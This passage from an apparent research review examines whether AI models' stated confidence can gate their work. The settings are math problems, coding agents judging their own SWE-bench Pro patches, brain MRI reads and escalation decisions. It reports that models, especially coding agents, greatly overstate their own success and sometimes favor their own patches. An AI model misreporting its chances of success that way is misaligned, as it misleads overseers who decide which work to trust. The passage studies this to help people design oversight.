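The overconfidence is beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence for the ranking is limited because it depends on nine successes, some of them closely related. One compactness argument solved two problems about magnetic constants, and the same kind of algebraic analysis solved three others, so the nine solutions represent about six separate lines of work.

To allow for this, Khaitan and colleagues sorted the 92 open problems into 66 groups and repeatedly drew random samples of whole groups. The 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. Chance could also explain the comparison at 75%. Even if all the problems were independent, 17 problems drawn at random from the 87 would include at least four of the nine successes about 7% of the time.

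Eight of the nine successes came from the lesser-known half of the list. AUROC within that half was 0.730, so the difference between the halves does not fully explain the ranking. The model solved one problem in the better-known half, to which it had given 50%, the lowest forecast allowed. AUROC there was 0.167, which means very little with only one success.

The model may also have solved more of the problems it ranked highly partly because it worked longer on them. Khaitan and colleagues do not report how many attempts, agents or tokens it used on each problem, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore doesn't establish that ranking saves computing time. The effort the forecasts assumed is also unclear, since the original list allowed several weeks of work and the paper describes one or two sessions.

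The model left out every problem it gave less than a 50% chance, so the study cannot show whether it recognizes hopeless problems. This matters more for ranking than for a gate with a high threshold. A mathematician choosing among all the open problems in the field would want the model to rule out most of them. Its forecasts might do that well, even though they separated the problems on its own list only moderately.

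Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, which they chose because in their experience it reasoned better about mathematics than Claude Fable. They suggest repeating the experiment with Claude Fable 5.1. Having mathematicians choose the problems and giving every attempt the same budget would also remove two of the main doubts about the ranking.

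## Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It usually produces a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code. Khaitan and colleagues asked for forecasts only before the work began, but a company using a coding agent can also ask it to estimate its chance of success during the work or after the code is finished. The company could use these estimates in a confidence gate for patches.

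Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested coding agents' estimates of their own success on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software problems. On average, a task requires changing 107 lines across four files, and automated tests determine whether the patch works. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.

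A separate session of the same model estimated the chance of success from 0 to 100%. It could read the project's files and version history but could not run or change any code. Before the work, it saw only the task and the project. During the work, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, it also saw the attempt so far. After the work, it saw the finished patch. In a fourth condition, it saw the same patch but was instructed to look for bugs before estimating.

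### Estimates before and after the work

| Model (tasks solved) | When asked | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
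| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate is far above the success rate. All nine Brier scores, which run from 0.26 to 0.77, are worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

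The estimates were also poor at separating working patches from broken ones. After the work, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance. Seeing the finished patch brought no visible improvement, as AUROC was slightly higher before the work for all three models. With 100 tasks, this difference could easily be random. For Claude, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

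Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser based on Chromium. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success. It identified the main risk as the agent needing the exact name of an internal Chromium setting without an outside reference to check. After the attempt, the model saw a patch that added the new option, checked for the right software version and seemed logical. It raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. With a 70% threshold for escalation, the first estimate would have sent the task to a human, while the second would have led to the patch being accepted.

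Combining the two estimates showed that discrimination can improve while calibration gets worse. Taking the higher of the "before" and "after" estimates gave GPT and Claude their best AUROC (0.68 and 0.65) but also their worst overconfidence (44 and 46 points). Taking the lower one improved ECE compared with the "after" estimate, but AUROC was only 0.57 and 0.54.

### Falling confidence during the work

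| Model | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. These falls would be a poor signal for stopping an attempt or calling in a programmer, because confidence fell about equally on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Average confidence in the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), so escalating the attempts with the largest falls would have tended to interrupt successful ones. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC had risen to 0.64 by the halfway point, but that figure is based on only 22 successes.

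Calibration improved for a while. Claude's expected calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, and GPT's fell from 0.32 to 0.19 by the last check. Estimates that start too high and fall on nearly every attempt will pass close to the true success rate at some point, so this improvement doesn't mean the models got better at judging their chances. Claude's estimates fell below that rate, to 17%, and then averaged 61% when the model was shown finished patches.

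Agents that search the web for hard-to-find answers have a similar problem. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three sets of research questions. Confidence stated at the end of a run had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal tested at the halfway point exceeded 0.60. One reason is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so confidence stated before a switch refers to an approach the agent later drops. On one benchmark, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Training can teach an agent to recognize at the first step which tasks it will fail, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that recognizing which attempts at the same task will fail is harder to teach.

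### Telling the model to look for bugs

A model asked whether a patch is correct tends to list what looks right about it. The bug-finding prompt was meant to counter this, and in one case it worked well. The task was to make Open Library's search return an extra identifier for each book, and the patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. With the ordinary prompt, the model described this as consistent with the existing code and estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. With the bug-finding prompt, it identified a later function that builds the response and omits the new field. It estimated 25%, and the patch failed. On another failed patch, the bug-finding prompt only lowered the estimate from 92% to 85%.

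On average, the prompt lowered estimates by 12 to 15 points and gave each model its best ECE of the three methods in the first table. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. Lowering the estimates is bound to improve calibration when most patches fail and most estimates are high, but it helps a gate only if the estimates fall further on broken patches than on working ones.

The bug-finding prompt did not help GPT distinguish working patches from broken ones. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on broken ones, and AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55. Kaddour and colleagues compared the prompt with Platt scaling, which uses known results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a success rate. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. Anyone with past results can therefore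 correct GPT's estimates more cheaply and accurately with Platt scaling than with the prompt.

An ECE of 0.01 does not make those estimates useful for a gate. Because confidence is so weakly related to the outcome, the fitted curve is nearly flat and gives most patches a probability near the overall success rate of 35%, much like Model A in the first section. The 0.01 probably also understates the error on new tasks, because an error that small on 100 tasks suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks.

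The prompt may have helped the other two models more. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. But neither difference was statistically significant. If the prompt had no such effect, chance alone would produce differences this large about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude.

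Asking a model to look for bugs can also make it report bugs in correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be wrong, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. A company that adopts a bug-finding prompt should therefore count the working patches it escalates to humans as well as the broken ones it catches.

### Do models favor their own patches?

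Each model was judging work by another session of itself, so favoritism could have inflated the estimates. To check, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. Only GPT rated its own patches higher. It gave them an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so some of that difference was justified. All four averages were well above the success rates on the full set, so favoritism is a poor explanation for the overconfidence.

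A preference for other features of the code can look like self-favoritism. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), when only one of two solutions included a written description of what the code does, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose that solution 84% of the time. The rate was 76% when neither solution was its own.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models were worse at telling their own working patches from broken ones in the conversation where they had written them (AUROC 0.89 to 0.92) than in a new one (0.99). This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers that appear in their own turn. Judging patches in a separate session, as in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, avoids this particular problem.

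### Which patches a gate would accept

Suppose a company had merged every patch with an estimated chance of success of at least 70% and sent the rest to programmers. The three models made 300 attempts, of which 216 failed. With the ordinary prompt, 72% of the failures got an estimate of at least 70%, so the company would have merged about 156 broken patches and sent only about 60 to programmers. Even if it had also merged all 84 working patches, 65% of the merged patches would have been broken, compared with 72% if it had merged every patch. With the bug-finding prompt, 45% of the failures got an estimate of at least 70%, so at least 54% of the merged patches would have been broken.

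These error rates are high partly because the agents failed so often, but the gate would also be weak for a better agent. By the odds calculation in the previous section, a gate that accepts 72% of failures can multiply the odds of success by at most $1/0.72 = 1.39$, and only if it accepts every success. For an agent that gets 80% of its patches right, the gate would raise the odds from 4 to at most 5.6. At least 15% of the accepted patches would still be broken, compared with 20% without the gate.

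A higher threshold would not have helped much with Gemini, because most of its estimates were near 100% whether or not the patch worked. Asking several models would not have been a simple fix either, because their errors overlapped. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

Kaddour and colleagues propose using estimates made before the work to decide which tasks to give an agent, and bug-finding estimates to decide which patches to accept. They did not test this combination. Their sample is large enough to establish overconfidence, since estimates made after the work exceeded actual success rates by 34 to 55 points, but too small to show how well the estimates rank patches. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its ranking could be no better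 than chance or moderately good.

### Why long tasks are hard to judge

Models of the same generation were not always overconfident about code. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting 93 easier tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The table compares their results with the "before" estimates on SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Easier tasks: estimate | Easier tasks: solved | Harder tasks: estimate | Harder tasks: solved |
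|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on the harder tasks) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |

Success rates fell by 46 to 59 points, but only Claude's estimate fell, by 13 points. GPT's estimate changed little, so it went from underconfident to badly overconfident. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and tools, but it suggests that the estimates hardly responded to difficulty. In Fradkin and Krishnan's follow-up, telling models how they had done on other tasks improved calibration somewhat, lowering the average ECE from 0.107 to 0.062.

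Long tasks also give a model more to judge than a single question does. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is spread over many decisions, tool calls and results, and that one mistake can affect everything after it. Agents also often stop without checking that a step worked. The Open Library patch failed because of a function the patch didn't change, so a reviewer who looked only at the changed line would have missed the problem.

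Small doubts also add up. If a patch must meet $n$ requirements, and each has an independent chance $p_i$ of being met, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If a patch must meet ten independent requirements and has a 95% chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all ten is about 60%. A model that judges the patch by general impression may give a figure closer to 95%, because each part looks fine.

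King and colleagues turned this into a method. A model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims and states its confidence in each, and software multiplies these confidences. With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B, the method cut ECE on coding runs from 0.18 to 0.09, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.57. As with GPT and the bug-finding prompt, calibration improved, but the ability to tell failures from successes did not. By King and colleagues' measure of the value of decisions to accept or reject a result, the method still beat asking the model directly for its confidence.

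### Agents from later in 2026

Developers have since released newer versions of all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. King and colleagues asked one of the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge finished runs by three other agents. On 900 runs at the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, of which 73% succeeded, its AUROC was 0.57 and its ECE was 0.20, compared with 0.27 if it had always stated 100%. On a benchmark of office tasks, where only 39% of runs succeeded, its AUROC was exactly 0.50 and its ECE was 0.58, close to the 0.61 it would have had if it had always stated 100%.

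In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then guessed their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently guessed too high, and on several runs it guessed in the mid-90s when it scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low. But when rebuilding the programming language PHP, both newer models guessed about 70% and actually scored 7% and 14.5%, so a model that usually underestimates its score can still greatly overestimate it when it fails badly.

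Some open models also overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested open models on command-line tasks and found that the estimates they gave before starting were 15 points too high for GLM-5.2 and 24 to 41 points too high for two small models.

The most encouraging results come from reviewers that can run code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude 5.5 models 90 patches that had all passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, though stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The models could write and run their own tests, and they gave a pass-or-fail verdict instead of a probability. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and only 2 of the 35 correct ones. For a pass-or-fail verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted, which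 here is 0.74.

If one patch in six were wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for patches of this kind, these rates would mean escalating about 14% of patches, and 9% of the rest would be wrong, compared with 17% of all patches. Reviewing only the escalated patches would save time, but 45% of the wrong patches would still get through, and more would with the other models and effort settings.

The true figure may be better, because the stricter test may check something the original request never asked for in 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable verdicts. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews patches this way.

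## A confidence gate for brain scans

A hospital could use a confidence gate on scans, as a software company could on patches. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested such a gate on brain MRI with eight open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They also examined how the gate changes when the scans come from healthy people instead of patients.

### Eight models and one question

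The 3,888 images were single slices, or flat cross-sections of the head. Of these, 1,206 came from BraTS 2024, a public collection of scans of people treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor. The collection includes expert outlines of tumor tissue and treatment-related changes. A slice counted as positive if its outlined area was at least 25 square millimeters, which made 840 slices positive and 366 negative. The other 2,682 slices came from healthy volunteers and counted as negative. Each model had to output whether a slice showed a tumor or gross abnormality, along with its confidence from 0 to 100.

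The researchers tried every possible threshold on the patients' slices. The last column of the table gives the largest share of slices that any threshold accepted with an error rate of 20% or less. The confidence column gives the range of average confidence across positive slices, negative slices from patients, and healthy slices.

| Model | Positive slices recognized | Healthy slices cleared | Average stated confidence | Patients' slices accepted at 20% error |
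|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42% | 96% | 88–90% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20% | 71% | 67–73% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 84% | 67–70% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 27% | 87–89% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 73% | 95% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 53% | 92–94% | 48.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 63% | 80–81% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 69% | 95–96% | 57.8% |

No threshold held the error rate to 5% or less for any model. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B kept 24.4% of the slices, and every other model kept at most 2.5%. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the results, so the failures are strong evidence, but the successes may not hold up on new scans.

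MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma-3-4B with further medical training, missed more than half of the lesions while stating 95% confidence on average. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) describes an earlier audit of six of these models on five questions about brain MRI. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model in that audit and also the most confident when wrong, at 97% on average.

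Stated confidence was also barely lower on hard cases. Qwen3.6-27B recognized the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% for the largest and 95% for the smallest.

The most accurate model on the patients' slices, Qwen3.6-27B, was right 66.3% of the time, while always answering "tumor" would have been right 69.7% of the time. By the odds calculation used for the conjectures, for the gate to raise accuracy from 66.3% to 95%, high confidence would have to be nearly ten times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

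### Splitting the link between confidence and correctness

A model's confidence can correlate with its accuracy for two reasons. Its confidence may be higher when a "tumor" answer is right than when it is wrong, which is what a gate needs. Or its confidence may be higher for "tumor" answers than for "no tumor" answers in general, and "tumor" answers may happen to be right more often among these patients.

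Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separated the two with a formula for covariance, which is positive when confidence tends to be higher on right answers and negative when it tends to be higher on wrong ones. Let $c$ be the stated confidence and let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A share $q$ of the answers are "tumor". These have average confidence $\mu_1$, and a share $r_1$ of them are right. For "no tumor", the corresponding figures are $\mu_0$ and $r_0$. By definition,

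$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = E[cz] - E[c]\,E[z]$$

where $E$ stands for an average. The same definition holds within each answer, so the average of $cz$ among "tumor" answers is $\text{Cov}_1 + \mu_1 r_1$, where $\text{Cov}_1$ is the covariance among those answers alone. Weighting the two answers by how often the model gives them yields

$$E[cz] = q\,(\text{Cov}_1 + \mu_1 r_1) + (1-q)(\text{Cov}_0 + \mu_0 r_0)$$

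The overall averages are $E[c] = q\mu_1 + (1-q)\mu_0$ and $E[z] = q r_1 + (1-q) r_0$. Subtracting their product and collecting terms leaves

$$\text{Cov}(c,z) = \underbrace{q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(r_1-r_0)}_{\text{which answer}} + \underbrace{q\,\text{Cov}_1 + (1-q)\,\text{Cov}_0}_{\text{within each answer}}$$

The first term is positive when the model states more confidence in the more reliable answer. This term varies with the population because $r_1$ and $r_0$ depend on how common tumors are. The other terms measure whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, among cases where it gave the same answer.

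Gemma-4-12B's confidence depended almost entirely on which answer it gave. Over all the slices, it averaged 96.9% on right "tumor" answers and 97.0% on wrong ones, and 90.5% on "no tumor" answers, whether right or wrong. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o, which gave most of its "yes" answers high confidence and most of its "no" answers low confidence when it looked for wrist fractures in X-rays.

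If confidence depends only on the answer, a gate can only accept everything or accept one of the two answers, which software could do without asking for confidence. For two models, accepting every "tumor" answer covered more of the patients' slices at the 20% limit than any confidence threshold did. With Gemma-4-12B, it covered 51.9%, compared with 48.3% for the best threshold. With MedGemma-4B, it covered 35.2%, while no threshold covered any, apparently because MedGemma was more confident in its "no tumor" answers, 62% of which were wrong.

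In other cases, confidence added information beyond the answer itself. Every model's "tumor" answers were wrong at least 14% of the time and its "no tumor" answers at least 54%, so accepting all of one answer could not meet a 10% error limit. Gemma-4-12B still kept a quarter of slices at that limit, which must reflect differences in confidence among slices with the same answer, even though the averages hide them. Qwen3.6-27B's "tumor" answers were wrong slightly more than 20% of the time, and removing a few of the less confident ones brought the error rate under the 20% limit.

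### From patients to healthy people

An invented example shows how the link can reverse. A model correctly answers "tumor" for 60% of slices with tumors and "no tumor" for 70% of slices without them. It always states 97% confidence for "tumor" and 90% for "no tumor", so the terms within each answer are zero. The table shows its results for 1,000 slices from each of two populations.

| | 700 slices with tumors | 100 slices with tumors |
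|---|---|---|
| "Tumor" answers, right and wrong | 420 and 90 | 60 and 270 |
| "No tumor" answers, right and wrong | 210 and 280 | 630 and 40 |
| Share of "tumor" answers that are right | 82% | 18% |
| Share of "no tumor" answers that are right | 43% | 94% |
| Covariance of confidence and correctness | +0.007 | −0.012 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Error rate above a 95% threshold | 18% | 82% |

The formula gives $0.51 \times 0.49 \times 0.07 \times (0.824 - 0.429) = 0.007$ for the first population and $0.33 \times 0.67 \times 0.07 \times (0.182 - 0.940) = -0.012$ for the second. The model behaves identically in both, but the gate is modestly useful in the first and harmful in the second. In the second population, which is mostly healthy, the gate accepts 330 answers, of which 270 are wrong, and sends doctors 670 answers, of which 630 are right.

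All eight real models showed the same reversal. The correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in patients and healthy volunteers, though it was close to zero for two models. Among healthy volunteers, every "tumor" answer is wrong and every "no tumor" answer is right, so the correlation shows only which answer the model states more confidently. For Gemma-4-12B, this correlation was −0.82.

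The two sets of scans differ in more than health. For example, the patients' images show only the brain, while the volunteers' also show the skull and scalp. To isolate the effect of how common tumors are, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reweighted the patients' slices as if only 10% showed a tumor. The share of Gemma-4-12B's "tumor" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%. They calculated this rather than running a new test, and assumed that the model's accuracy on slices with tumors and on slices without them would stay the same.

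Testing a gate only on healthy people could therefore mislead a hospital by making models that miss most tumors look the safest. Every error in such a test is a false alarm, so a model that always answered "no tumor" would score perfectly. InternVL2.5-8B was wrong on only 4% of the healthy slices and met the 5% limit without escalating anything, but it missed 58% of the positive slices from patients. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also met the 20% limit without escalating anything, but it missed 96% of the positive slices.

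Sabbaghziarani and colleagues recommend testing a gate separately on each population it will be used on, with thresholds chosen on people who aren't in the test. The share of positive cases can differ even within one hospital, for example between cancer follow-up scans and scans for headaches.

### Limits of the MRI test

The models saw one slice at a time, whereas a radiologist looks through a whole scan and compares several types of image. The labels are also imperfect. Experts drew the outlines using several types of MRI, so a change they marked may be invisible on the one image the model saw. The outlines include scar tissue and cavities left by surgery. A slice without an outline may still show a real change, and no radiologist checked the individual slices.

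Label errors matter most for the 5% limit, which even a perfect model would miss if more than 5% of the labels were wrong. As a partial check, the researchers limited the data to slices with large lesions and negative slices well away from any outlined area. They ran this check on four models, and still no threshold met the 5% limit for any of them. The results at the 20% limit were less stable. The share of slices kept for GLM-4.6V-Flash rose from 2.5% to 56% because its "tumor" answers now fell just within the limit.

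The models were also small by commercial standards, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and were used without further training for this task. The results are good evidence against using these models' stated confidence as a gate on these images, but they don't show how a model that reads scans well would do.

### Other medical questions

Stated confidence looks better calibrated on written medical questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six commercial models 100 exam questions in each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, at 0.060, and answered 89% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 followed at 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127.

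Calibration varied between specialties, from an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of the measured calibration error is noise. Still, a single confidence threshold chosen using a mix of specialties could let through far more errors in some than in others. Boie and colleagues compared the models on calibration and accuracy, but not on discrimination.

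Questions about images are harder. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on radiology images and found all of them overconfident. Larger models were no better calibrated overall. Rescaling the stated confidence of the medium-sized models cut their average ECE on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. As expected, rescaling did not change AUROC, which improved only when the researchers added a second signal, measuring whether the model's answer depended on the image.

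In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested gates with a stricter method. It uses questions with known answers to find a threshold that, with 95% probability, keeps the error rate on similar new questions within a limit. No threshold on the models' ratings of their own answers met a 20% limit on any of three sets of medical image questions. Thresholds on a measure based on token probabilities met it while accepting 11.5% of answers on one set and 7.1% on another. These shares are low partly because one threshold had to work for five models whose accuracy ranged from 31% to 72%.

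The usefulness of stated confidence can also depend on the prompt. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on identifying nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon. MedGemma-27B gave the same confidence to 96% of 10,004 images, and its AUROC was 0.50. Ranking the images by the tissue the model named worked much better than ranking them by its confidence. But when the prompt set out step-by-step rules, MedGemma's confidence became about as useful for choosing images to escalate as that of Gemma-3-27B, the general model it was built from.

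Gemma-3's AUROC was 0.70, and its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones even among images it had given the same label. It still made a poor gate because only 35.5% of its answers were right. Escalating the least confident 15% would have raised accuracy on the rest to just 40.4%.

More capable models can have the same problem. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini on photographs of skin conditions. Each model's confidence averaged slightly above 4 out of 5 and was almost unrelated to how confident three dermatologists had been about the same case. The researchers advise against using the models' confidence to decide which cases a doctor sees.

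### Gates that worked better

Some 2026 results are much more favorable. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of lung nodules and rescaled the models' stated confidence using separate cases. The gate let a language model decide 76.5% of cases and passed the rest to a specialized image model. The combined system's F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, was 88%. However, the descriptions came from radiologists' ratings, so the gate would not save radiologists the work of examining the scans.

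*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on the records of 546 emergency admissions. The system normally uses Jev, the model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing its confidence as text. The gate accepted 269 diagnoses, of which 265 were right. It sent 67 of the system's 71 wrong diagnoses to doctors.

Bao and colleagues also replaced the decisive test results in each record with normal findings. The system's overall accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%. At the same threshold, the gate accepted only 4.2% of cases, but about 16% of those were wrong, compared with 1.5% before.

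The best result for a chat model's own stated confidence comes from Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*. They asked GPT-5 to look at images from inside the bladder and give the probability of each of four tissue types, two of them malignant. On the 1,433 images taken in ordinary white light, 86.7% of its answers were right.

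The gate accepted "malignant" when the two malignant types had a combined probability of at least 85%, and "benign" when it was 5% or less. It sent everything else to a urologist. The team chose these limits by counting a missed tumor as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a referral as 0.15 times as bad. The gate accepted the model's answers for 62% of the images, and 98.1% of those answers were right. These figures imply about 17 errors among 889 accepted images, compared with about 190 if the model had decided every case.

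A separate limit for each answer helps with the problem that the MRI test exposed. A single threshold accepts whichever answer the model states more confidently, while separate limits can be stricter for the answer that is more dangerous to get wrong. The same procedure can also show that a model is useless as a gate, as it did for the smaller GPT-5-Nano, where the best rule was to send every image to a urologist.

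The images came from only 23 patients, all having surgery for bladder tumors, and the results include the 20% of images that the team had used to set the limits. Nearly two thirds of the white-light images showed malignant tissue, which would be unusual in routine checks. If only one in ten showed malignant tissue and GPT-5 otherwise behaved the same, the published rates suggest that roughly one in five of the accepted "malignant" answers would be wrong, but the error rate over all accepted images would rise only to about 5%. GPT-5's gate would depend less on the population than Gemma-4-12B's because GPT-5's confidence separates right from wrong answers much better.

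## Eight models choosing between acting and escalating

In the gates described so far, software compares a model's confidence with a threshold. Many agents have no such software, and the model itself decides whether to go ahead or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make this choice. It inferred from their behavior how confident they were and how confident they needed to be before acting, without asking them for a confidence figure.

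### The cheapest threshold

The costs of errors and reviews determine how sure a model should be. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's decision is right, $c_\ell$ the cost of a review and $c_w$ the cost of an error. Escalating always costs $c_\ell$. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, so its average cost is $(1-p)\,c_w$. Escalating is cheaper when $c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w$, which rearranges to

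$$p < \tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

This is the simplest version of Chow's rule from the first section.

Suppose a review costs \$5 and an error costs \$20. The model should then escalate any decision with less than a 75% chance of being right. If it overstates its chances by 15 points, it will treat a 65% chance as 80% and act. The expected cost of acting is 35% of \$20, or \$7, instead of the \$5 for a review.

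A model that adds $\mu$ to all its estimates behaves as if the threshold were $\tau^* - \mu$, which is 60% here. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. The table shows the increase, assuming the true chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| Bias in the model's estimates | Threshold in effect | Average cost per decision |
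|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | \$3.75 |
| 5 points too high | 70% | \$3.80 |
| 15 points too high | 60% | \$4.20 |
| 15 points too low | 90% | \$4.20 |

Acting on every decision would cost \$5.00, and so would escalating every decision. A small bias adds little cost because it affects only cases near the threshold, where acting and escalating cost almost the same. Tripling the bias multiplies the extra cost by nine. A company that knew about a uniform 15-point overstatement could avoid the extra cost by setting the threshold at 90%.

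The formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability $a$, escalating costs $c_\ell + (1-a)\,c_w$ on average, and the threshold falls to $a - c_\ell/c_w$. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives the same threshold for an agent that can pass its work to a more senior one. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, the threshold in the example would be 70%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that reviewers also become less reliable as they receive more escalations, so the best threshold depends on their workload.

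Some kinds of error may also be worse than others. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a river is warm enough to harm salmon. They counted a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad as a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should act on a "safe" prediction only if it is at least 99% sure, but on a "harmful" one if it is at least 67% sure.

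Such extreme thresholds require very accurate probabilities. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the classifier's risk of error, and it ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). Using it still led to a greater loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews per day against 0.416, because it had to distinguish risks just above 1% from those just below and had only 1,195 training examples.

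### Hotels, loans, comments and films

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. A prediction counted as right if it matched the record, even if the lender's decision had been unwise. The person who receives an escalated case is therefore always counted as right in this experiment.

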